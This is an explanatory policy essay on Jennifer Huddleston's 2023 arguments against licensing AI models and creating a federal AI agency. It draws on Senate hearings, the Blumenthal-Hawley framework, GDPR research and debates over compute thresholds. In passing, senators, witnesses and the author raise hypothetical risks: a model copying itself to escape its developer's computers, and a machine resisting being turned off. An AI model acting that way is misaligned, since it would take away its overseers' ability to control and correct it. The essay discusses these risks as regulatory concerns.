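# Jennifer Huddleston's case against licensing AI models and creating a federal AI agency

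## The 2023 Senate proposals for AI licences and a new agency

Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer by training, is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Her Cato staff profile, *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy among her subjects, with a particular interest in how new technology and the administrative state (the federal agencies that write and enforce rules) affect each other.

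In September 2023 Huddleston published a short article in the magazine *Reason* against two linked ideas that had won support in the Senate. Developers would need a government licence for advanced AI models, and a new federal agency would issue it. She argued that licences would protect large companies and that one agency for all of AI would reach too far. The ideas had gained prominence four months earlier, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommended them to a Senate subcommittee.

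### What a licence is

Under a licensing regime, nobody may build or release an AI model without government permission, which the government can refuse or later withdraw. Most other kinds of regulation let the company go ahead without permission. A disclosure rule requires it to publish facts about the model, such as its known faults. In an audit, outsiders check the model or the company, but a bad result does not by itself keep a product off the market. Under liability rules, someone who has been harmed can sue, and a court can order the company to pay. Registration is the most like a licence, since the company must file details with the government, but it does not have to wait for approval. *AI Regulation*, a study hosted at Stanford University, treats registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools, each with its own practical difficulties.

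One can also support an AI agency while opposing licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) rejects licences as impractical and anti-competitive but recommends a dedicated regulator to write and enforce standards for AI.

Much of the dispute is about competition, so a few terms need defining. An incumbent is a company already established in a market. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that a newcomer must overcome before it can compete. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. AI's breadth also matters, because it is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity or the internet.

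### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists three witnesses: Altman, the AI scientist Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

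Altman explained his plan most clearly when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Second, he proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Third, he proposed independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency to check whether a model met the standards.

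Which models the rule covers depends on the threshold, the level of capability or computing power above which it applies. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on the threshold in an exchange that Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. Altman thought computing power would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define it by what a model can do. When Ossoff pushed for examples, Altman gave the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

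Altman also meant the line to spare smaller firms. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He said an agency risked imposing a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use and modify), but not a full exemption, because a smaller model can still do great harm. He did not think the models of the day needed a licence. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Altman later changed his position on licensing, but in May 2023 he was its best-known advocate.

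Marcus wanted a stricter system in one respect, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Before releasing a product to something like 100 million people, an AI developer would have to make a safety case showing outside scientists why the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted a nimble agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and he thought this required a cabinet-level organisation. Marcus supported licensing, but when Welch asked in May about the dangers of an agency, he raised regulatory capture, the objection Huddleston would make in September. He warned that rules could become so burdensome that only the big companies could follow them, without really improving safety.

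Montgomery argued for what IBM called precision regulation, which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk to people is greatest, rather than the technology itself. When the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered "I don't think so", but she conceded that some tools might need a licence. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, though she agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that they lacked resources and some of the legal powers they needed. Later, when questioned by the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker, she acknowledged that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well.

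Graham and Welch were the clearest supporters among the senators. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted an agency that could put a careless developer out of business. Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" needed an agency, as it had created commissions for the railways and Wall Street. Booker leaned the same way, pointing out that several federal agencies regulate cars. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, hoped for a great American agency but wondered what it could do about AI from abroad.

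The two senators who later wrote the licensing proposal were less sure. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise, and estimated that government regulation had produced five failures for every success. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the subcommittee's senior minority member, went further. He has little affection for large companies, but his objection was close to a libertarian one. He said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are meant to watch, and that he would rather let people sue.

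The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) lists a separate hearing that the Senate Homeland Security committee held the same day on the government's own use of AI. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI*, which summarises both hearings, found general agreement among senators and witnesses that the federal government should regulate AI, but disagreement about how and how far.

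### The safety case for permission before release

Supporters of licensing began with how little anyone knew about AI systems. Marcus told the subcommittee that even the makers did not entirely understand how their systems worked and could not remotely guarantee their safety. A company could still offer one to the whole public without any outside review. Courts and existing agencies could deal with wrong answers afterwards, but the supporters believed that AI might cause far graver harm.

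Biology was the most concrete example. At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He feared that AI would enable many more people to misuse biology. Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, said that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in about two years, and that they might come sooner.

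Another concern was control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said his field's stated goal was general-purpose artificial intelligence. In his opening statement (Russell, 2023, in *AI Regulation*), he asked how people could forever keep power over entities that would eventually be more powerful than they are. Blumenthal had in mind a cruder version of the problem, in which a machine resists being turned off.

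The argument for a licence rather than a milder rule is that some harms could not be remedied after release. Damages would not undo a pandemic, and a recall would not stop a model that had already copied itself to computers outside its maker's control. If such harms are possible, the useful check comes before release, and a licence requires companies to wait for it. Disclosure tells the public about a danger but leaves the decision with the company that profits from going ahead. Even for smaller harms, Marcus doubted that lawsuits would be enough, since litigation can take a decade and existing laws predate AI. He still wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several.

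Regret over social media helped the supporters. Senators of both parties wished they had acted sooner, and they particularly regretted Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Shortly before the July hearing, the White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven leading companies. These did not reassure the senators either. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

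This is a serious argument, and a preference for free markets does not answer it. Its weak point in 2023 was the test for danger, because a licence could hold back a dangerous model only if the licensing body could recognise one. Drug regulators have clinical trials, with decades of practice behind them. For AI, Altman named a few worrying capabilities when senators pressed him but offered to send the details later, and Marcus told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm in its full breadth. The evidence on biology came from a developer's own study and concerned what models might soon do.

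### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The record of the July hearing, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Blumenthal had by then concluded that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency", which would also pay for research into countermeasures against out-of-control AI systems. The first possible rule he listed was a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. Hawley devoted his opening remarks to corporate power. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230.

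In September 2023 the two senators published a one-page Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The first of its five parts was licensing. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Both would have had to register with an independent oversight body, which would also have run the licensing.

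To get a licence, a developer would have had to file information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. The licence seems to apply to the company, since the senators wrote of audits of "companies seeking licenses". They did not specify who would appoint the body's members, what test score a model would need, or on what grounds the body could reject a company.

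The senators' proposal went well beyond what Altman had asked for. He had wanted licences for future systems above a threshold, with existing ones exempt, but the senators set no threshold of capability or computing power and named the model his company was already selling. They also included high-risk uses, an approach similar to IBM's, which would have covered developers of facial recognition whose systems had nothing to do with artificial general intelligence. A small company could have needed a licence because of what customers did with its product.

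Hawley's complaints from May influenced the framework, which would subject the oversight body's staff to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators explicitly aimed these rules at capture and at the revolving door, the movement of officials between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The second part of the framework would let people sue AI companies for harm. The remaining parts dealt with export controls on advanced AI, transparency (including a public database of serious incidents), and protections for consumers and children.

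Supporters wanted the framework to be more detailed. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the scheme and asked for legislation with specific criteria for which systems would need a licence, including thresholds that the oversight body could adjust over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also backed licensing, and its director had told a House committee in June that a new agency might be necessary. On 12 September, six days before Huddleston's article came out, the subcommittee heard from Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*).

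The framework never became law. CSET, citing news reports, had expected it to form the basis of a bill, but a year later the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as proposed. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Unlike the framework, the bill had a threshold. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer that deployed such a model without taking part in the government's evaluation programme would face a fine of $1 million a day.

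Before deployment, the tests would assess whether people could turn the system into a weapon and whether its developer could lose control of it. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill tasked the Department of Energy with producing evidence to guide later federal oversight. The bill dropped facial recognition and other high-risk uses, and replaced the proposed independent body with an existing department.

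## Huddleston's argument that licences protect large companies

Huddleston made her fullest case against licensing in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023), dated 18 September. This was four months after Altman's testimony, and she now had a specific proposal to oppose, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. In June she had filed *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy* (Huddleston, 2023) with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had asked for views on how to hold AI systems accountable. There she objected to pre-emptive rules that assume a technology is harmful until someone proves otherwise. In a July interview, PYMNTS's *Cato Institute* (2023), she warned against attempts to regulate AI as a whole but did not mention licences or incumbents.

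### How a licence could entrench incumbents

Huddleston expected legislation under which an AI model would need a "license to deploy" from the government. She argued briefly that large companies can afford a licence and can also spend heavily on dealing with the agency to obtain favourable terms. They can then use their influence with the agency to shape the requirements and push up the cost, which keeps newcomers out. A start-up that faces the cost might sell itself to a larger firm instead of paying it.

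Huddleston thought it ironic that some sponsors of licensing were among the loudest critics of concentration in the technology industry, since requiring a licence would protect the leading companies from competition. Hawley is one of these critics. She was also concerned that OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing.

The claim about affordability is the strongest part of the argument, and Altman had conceded it in May. But it applies to audits and reporting rules too, since they also cost money and a small firm has fewer sales to spread the expense over. A licence adds a wait for a decision and the chance of a refusal. A start-up with a single product may run out of money during a six-month delay that a company with many products could survive. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay written soon after Altman's testimony, predicted that investors would hesitate to back a company that might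 fail to get a licence. If so, some start-ups would struggle to raise money before they had applied.

A Brookings article distinguishes a licence's power to exclude from the conditions attached to it. It traces licensing back to an English law of 1552 that required licences for alehouses, and calls a licence first of all "an act of exclusion". A government can impose similar conditions on everybody without requiring a licence. That would remove the risk of refusal, though a small firm would still have to pay for compliance.

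Huddleston appealed to the history of licensing to support her claim that large firms shape the requirements, but she gave no example. The investor Bill Gurley offered one from telecommunications, which Fortune (2023) reported the day before her article appeared. His firm had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless technology many mayors hoped to use for free city wi-fi. Gurley said that Verizon and Comcast responded to the plan in Philadelphia by lobbying for state bills to protect them from such challengers, and that similar rules spread to other states. His account is a fair example of established firms using regulation against a cheaper rival, although he had money in the losing side and the incumbents lobbied a legislature rather than a licensing agency.

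AI regulation is also vulnerable to capture because so many of the experts work for the companies. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst whose views appear in R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, argues that incumbents often write AI regulation because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework left a lot of room for this, since somebody would still have had to write its tests, and the people who knew most about testing advanced models worked for their developers. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would have stopped officials from profiting personally, but they would not have given the oversight body its own scientists. With enough money to hire them, the body would have depended less on the companies, so capture is a real risk of licensing but not inevitable.

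Huddleston was most cautious about acquisitions, writing only that a licence "could possibly" encourage start-ups to sell. If the licence covers the company, as the framework seems to have intended, a buyer that already holds one can take over a start-up's model and save it most of the expense of licensing. The start-up is then worth more to that buyer than it is on its own. If every model needs a separate licence, the buyer saves less, though its staff already know the process. Start-ups also sell for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as a need for computing power. Showing that licensing causes sales would require comparing how often start-ups sold before and after such a rule, and Huddleston cited no such comparison.

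### A worked example of the cost

Economists would call much of the expense a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying rules that is about the same for small and large firms. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in staff, testing and legal advice. That is 0.5% of the annual budget of a company with $1 billion to spend, but 50% of the budget of a company with $10 million. The smaller company would probably never apply.

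The figures are invented, because nobody could estimate the cost of a framework that did not define its tests. Anthropic said that training its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. If that meant $30 million, the hypothetical licence would have added about 17% to the training cost.

If licences were required only above a threshold of computing power that the $10 million company's models never reach, its cost would fall from $5 million to nothing, and the example would lose its most striking part. Huddleston's article does not address this possibility, even though Altman's plan had included a threshold from the start. The senators' framework had no threshold, so her objection was stronger against their version than against his.

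Part of the argument still holds with a threshold. Suppose the small company does well, its budget grows to $100 million, and its next model crosses the threshold. It would then owe the full $5 million, or 5% of its budget, ten times the share its billion-dollar rival pays. It could pay, keep its models just below the threshold, or sell itself to the rival. The threshold therefore moves the barrier from market entry to the point where a growing company begins to challenge the leaders, which is a problem for anyone worried about market concentration. But the argument is much weaker than it would be without a threshold, because a promising company can usually raise 5% of its budget, while few could raise 50%. The delay and the risk of refusal would matter more to such a company than the bill.

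### What happened to mobile apps under GDPR

No country had licensed advanced AI models for long enough to show how licensing affects newcomers. The closest evidence comes from the effects of other costly rules. One of the largest studies examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR gave people rights over their personal data, restricted what companies could do with it, and allowed fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger.

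*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019, recording every quarter which apps were available and how many installations and ratings each had. Its reasoning about entry is close to Huddleston's. A developer launches an app if the expected revenue exceeds the development cost, so a rule that raises the cost or lowers the revenue eliminates projects that would have been barely worthwhile.

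About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. Over a third of all available apps disappeared around that time. Most of them were little used, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage.

The fall in new apps was more serious. The researchers discovered many apps some months after launch, so a simple count would have understated entry in recent quarters. They corrected for this by comparing groups of new apps at the same age. Entry fell by 47.2% after GDPR, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, which the paper's abstract rounds to half. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the law also discouraged apps that many people would have used. Usage of each new group of apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as entry. If developers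 could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the missing apps would mostly have been failures and usage would have fallen much less.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey included only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

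The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. It would need similar apps that GDPR did not affect, but developers around the world had European users. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left, against 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the law's reach beyond Europe, but something else could have been driving apps out everywhere. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) of Oxford argued that the paper lacked both a control and a key variable, and that it probably overestimated the exits.

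Some evidence does suggest that GDPR was responsible. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter of the law taking effect as apps that asked for none (29.7% against 15.6%), as one would expect if a privacy law was the cause. New entries also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to explain the decline. GDPR probably reduced entry considerably, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

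Opponents of regulation sometimes apply this evidence to AI licences with too little care. GDPR did not require developers to get permission before a launch, so the study contains no evidence on delays or refusals, and a licence might deter more of the firms it covers. But GDPR was harsher than a safety licence would be in another respect, because it reduced revenue as well as raising costs. Among surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue under the new rules. The app market is also much larger. Before GDPR, developers were adding about 200,000 apps to Google's store every quarter, many of them tiny, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. These differences mean that the 47% fall in app launches cannot be used to estimate how many AI developers a licence would deter.

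The researchers also did not measure whether the largest app companies gained market share, as Huddleston feared would happen in AI. Their results support her claim that costs keep newcomers out, and they also found that some of these newcomers would have succeeded. The results are most relevant to the part of the framework that covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, where a small developer could easily have needed a licence. They are much less relevant to a licence that applies only to a few companies at the frontier.

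### Where to draw the line

Defenders of licensing can therefore answer much of Huddleston's argument with a good threshold, but finding one is difficult. Computing power was the obvious candidate, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and an agency can check the figure without judging what the model can do. California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, uses 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model, the same number as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of that year.

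By the end of 2026, that number no longer distinguished the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some of the most capable models in the industry and that many had used far fewer operations. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

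A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25, so an equally dangerous model falls below the threshold. Second, as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are nowhere near the frontier, and the rule starts to cover small firms it was meant to exempt.

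Lowering the threshold deals with only one of these problems. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested cutting the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level, as 自由時報 also reported. The rule would then cover many of the efficient models again, until efficiency improves another tenfold. If the same threshold applied to every developer, it would also cover more small companies, which would then face the fixed costs. Limiting the rule to large developers avoids this, but it exempts small companies even if their models are dangerous.

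A threshold based on what a model can do, which Altman preferred, would not become outdated in the same way. McCandlish likewise thinks governments should pay more attention to what models can do. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. If every developer must run the tests, small firms again face a fixed cost, before they know whether they need a licence.

Kaplan considers another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He was discussing limits that AI companies might adopt for themselves, not licences. Even for that purpose, the measure has drawbacks. For example, it does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make a model much more capable in that stage without changing its pretraining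 loss.

Thresholds can still be useful. An agency could revise the number every year, or combine computing power with company size and a cheap first round of tests. But each revision would give companies another chance to lobby, and the firms above the threshold would have the best information about where to set it. Huddleston's concern about who designs the requirements is a stronger objection here than her concern about cost.

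### Computing costs and the motives of large companies

A licence fee may also be trivial next to the other costs of competing at the frontier. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The imaginary $5 million licence would be about 0.05% of that quarter's spending. Catching Anthropic would take billions with or without a licence requirement, and a company that can raise that much will hardly notice the fee. Even the R Street Institute essay, which also warns of capture, describes advantages of size that don't come from regulation, such as economies of scale and the cost to customers of switching suppliers.

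This reply works well for companies that want to rival the leaders across the board, but less well for a company that wants to build one excellent model. Anthropic's total covers far more than a single training run, and the Claude figures show that a developer with good algorithms can do a lot with less computing power. The cost and delay of a licence would matter more if money for chips became less decisive. The effect of a licence also depends on how open the market already is. Huddleston later told a House subcommittee that the AI industry was "still in its infancy". If she is right, a licence could still discourage many potential challengers.

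Her remark about OpenAI and Microsoft raises the question of what their support proves. The economist Bruce Yandle's well-known theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" is named after campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales in the American South, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers quietly welcomed because a ban removed their legal competition. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle (2024) applied the theory to Altman's testimony and asked what happens when the Baptists are also the bootleggers. A week after the hearing, The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* had already pointed to a long history of incumbents demanding that the government regulate them.

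That history is a reason to read a company's proposal carefully, but it does not show that the proposal is bad. An executive may support a rule because it will hurt competitors, because he fears what his own product could do, or for both reasons. The bootleggers' profits did not show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. AI companies have also opposed regulation, lobbying against rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Anyone who counts their support against a rule should arguably also count their opposition in its favour.

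The details of the proposals are better evidence of motive. A company that wanted protection from competition would presumably ask for requirements that burden its smaller rivals more than itself, but Altman asked for the opposite. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed the plan without a threshold, under which small developers would have had the most to fear.

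## Her argument against a single AI agency, and her alternative

Huddleston objects to licences because they keep newcomers out of the AI industry, and to a new AI agency because it could interfere in most other industries as well. Congress could adopt either proposal without the other, by creating an agency with no power to license anything or by giving the licensing to an existing department. If licences were free and arrived the next day, most of her worries about competition would go away, but she would still object to a new agency issuing them.

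### Why she thinks an AI agency would reach too far

Huddleston argued in Reason that because AI is a general-purpose technology, its regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy. Banks use AI to assess loans and hospitals use it to read scans, so an AI agency would have some authority over both, alongside their existing regulators. She suggested that the United States had resisted calls for a digital regulator because such a body could grow far beyond its creators' expectations, and because rapid change makes regulatory capture more likely.

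The agency's reach would depend on how Congress defined AI, and a broad definition could let it regulate even spellcheckers. In her June 2023 comments, Huddleston defined AI as any machine that can complete a task requiring human intelligence, which includes customer-service chatbots and driving directions that adjust for traffic. In a statement on AI transparency the same year, she added autocorrect, spellcheckers and translation software. She was criticising proposals to make products disclose that they use AI. She argued that nearly every product would carry the notice and that consumers would tire of it without learning anything useful.

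In her July interview with PYMNTS, she expressed "a lot of caution" about calls to "regulate AI writ large". She pointed out that harm from collecting and using data may look different in agriculture than in education. A single body would therefore have considerable power over the fields it oversaw but know too little about most of them. She also insisted that Congress should formally delegate authority before any agency regulates AI, because she expected several existing agencies to rush to claim the subject.

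That last prediction could count against her argument, since competition between agencies for authority is one of the usual reasons for putting a single body in charge. She could reply that overlapping claims are a reason for Congress to draw clearer boundaries between agencies.

A larger difficulty is that some risks do not belong to any sector. A banking regulator can deal with a biased loan model, but if a general model helps someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the model itself and no industry's regulator is clearly responsible for it. An agency confined to frontier models could handle such risks without regulating spellcheckers or farms. Huddleston's objection is therefore strong against an agency for all of AI but fairly weak against a narrow one. The Blumenthal-Hawley oversight body, which would have covered high-risk uses, would have fallen between the two.

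The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had made a similar objection on the day of Altman's testimony. Its analyst Hodan Omaar said that one agency for all AI made as little sense as one agency for all human decision-making. The criteria for judging harm in consumer finance are very different from those in healthcare, which is why each has its own regulator. Like Huddleston, she noted that the United States had never set up a federal internet agency.

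But Omaar wanted Congress to do much more. She called for bills on algorithmic accountability, a national privacy framework, more technical expertise inside federal regulators, and an AI strategy for each sector. Her statement was about competence, which better staff can improve. Huddleston also worries about power, which a more expert agency might use more confidently.

Britain has tried something close to Omaar's model. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, the UK government proposed AI principles for existing regulators to apply within their own remits.

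### The four principles

Huddleston set out her alternative in a November 2023 post for the Cato Institute, where she proposed four principles. She favours a light-touch approach, under which people are free to use a new technology unless someone shows a specific harm that existing law does not cover. The opposite is a permissioned approach, under which developers must seek government permission before they release a product.

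1. **Review existing law first.** Policymakers should find out which harms the law already covers, and only then consider filling gaps. They should also look for rules to repeal or relax. One option is a sandbox, in which a regulator suspends some rules so that companies can test a product, for example in healthcare or finance.
2. **Limit conflicting state laws.** At least 25 states considered AI legislation in 2023. Huddleston wanted any federal framework to include preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. Her model was the way some states stop cities from banning Airbnb rentals but let them keep their rules on noise and rubbish. States could not broadly regulate or ban AI, but they could decide how their own governments use it.
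3. **Teach people about AI.** She preferred education to regulation as a response to deepfakes and misinformation, arguing that society had adapted to photography and video.
4. **Restrain the government's own use.** Agencies should remove needless barriers to using AI, but with clear limits in areas such as law enforcement, to protect civil liberties.

The first two principles can conflict. Much of the existing law Huddleston relies on is state law, including most of the rules that let injured people sue. A federal statute could exempt "generally applicable" state laws from preemption, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* warns that nobody knows precisely how courts would interpret the phrase. A carelessly written preemption law could therefore remove the protection that was supposed to make new regulation unnecessary.

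Where companies and consumers need more certainty, Huddleston would use "soft law", such as best practices drawn up by working groups of companies, officials and other interested parties. These are easier to update than a statute. They can acquire some legal force, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent may look at the standards that careful companies follow. But the same industry that she expects to capture an agency would help write them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) considered it unwise to rely entirely on self-regulation for frontier systems.

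### How existing law would handle a voice-cloning fraud

Fraud is one of Huddleston's examples of a harm that existing law probably covers. Suppose a criminal copies a young man's voice from a video, calls his grandmother, and persuades her to send $8,000 for bail. At a Senate forum that November, Huddleston (2023) proposed asking in such cases where the harm occurs and whether existing law already addresses it.

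A caller who uses AI to imitate someone's voice in a scam causes the harm, and his conduct is plainly illegal. Federal wire fraud law prohibits using interstate communications in schemes to obtain money through false pretences, whether he imitates the voice himself or uses software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) takes much the same view of AI impersonation scams. A new crime of "AI fraud" would therefore add little.

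Catching the scammer is harder, because he may be abroad and software lets him make thousands of calls for little more than the price of one. That requires more investigators, which neither a licence nor an AI agency would supply. Huddleston's third principle might help more, if it led to people being taught to hang up and ring their grandson back.

The law is least clear about the company that sold the cloning software. It did not intend the fraud, so it is probably not guilty of wire fraud, and the outcome of a negligence suit against it would be uncertain. Huddleston compares AI to a hammer, and nobody bans hammers just because someone might misuse one. But unlike a hammer manufacturer, a company that runs a cloning service on its own computers handles every request, and could ask for proof that the speaker agreed.

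A rule requiring such proof would fit Huddleston's approach reasonably well because it would be narrow and address a specific gap. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the White House's March 2026 legislative framework instead asked Congress to strengthen enforcement against AI scams, but also to prohibit penalties on developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, such a law could protect the cloning company even if it had ignored obvious abuse.

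### The early internet and the missing European giants

Huddleston's main historical evidence is American internet policy in the 1990s, when policymakers presumed the internet would be free unless regulation proved necessary. One example is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales for three years. Adam Thierer credited the act with helping digital innovation, according to the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*.

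The precedent shows that a general-purpose technology can flourish without its own agency, but not that an agency would have stopped it from flourishing. The United States also leads the world in pharmaceuticals, even though the Food and Drug Administration regulates them.

The internet is also an imperfect model for her proposal. Congress gave internet companies liability protection through Section 230, as well as leaving them alone. Huddleston's case for AI depends on existing law continuing to apply, so AI companies under her principles could face more liability than early internet companies did. That makes her proposal more defensible, but it also means the internet's success in the 1990s did not test her approach.

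Her other comparison is with Europe. In Reason, she wrote that no European firms are among the largest internet companies, and blamed a culture that requires innovators to go to regulators first. She is right about the absence, but her explanation is doubtful. Amazon and Google were already very large when GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services in general. Europe did have stricter data protection law from the 1990s, which may have contributed.

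American companies' lead over European ones has other plausible causes. American start-ups had more venture capital and a huge home market with one main language, while European companies had to expand across many countries. An early lead then tends to grow. Thierer, who shares many of Huddleston's views, told Congress that digital markets have strong economies of scale and network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. He was arguing against a patchwork of state laws, but the same effects would have helped American companies keep their lead whatever the rules.

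China also weakens the comparison, because it requires licences for commercial websites yet produced Tencent and Alibaba. This doesn't show that licensing made them successful, since China also kept out many of their American rivals. On its own, a list of large companies by country is very weak evidence about the effects of regulation. The GDPR app study is much better evidence that rules can deter new products.

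### Wheeler's case for a regulator without licences

The most interesting reply to Huddleston comes from Tom Wheeler, who agrees with her about licences and wrote the Brookings article rejecting them. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, these licences restricted competition and enriched their holders. Broadcasters' licences originally came with public duties, such as promoting a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed.

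He also thought that licensing only the largest developers would miss much of the danger, because open-source models would escape the rule. He compared them to the pirate radio stations that the FCC kept having to shut down, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

Wheeler nevertheless called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted to keep the standards and the agency but drop the licence. The standards would cover everyone who offers AI, and would concern its effects rather than its design. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC limits because it gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC was concerned with whether the toy interfered with other devices, not with how it worked. Building codes similarly require a house to withstand an earthquake without specifying how to hammer a nail.

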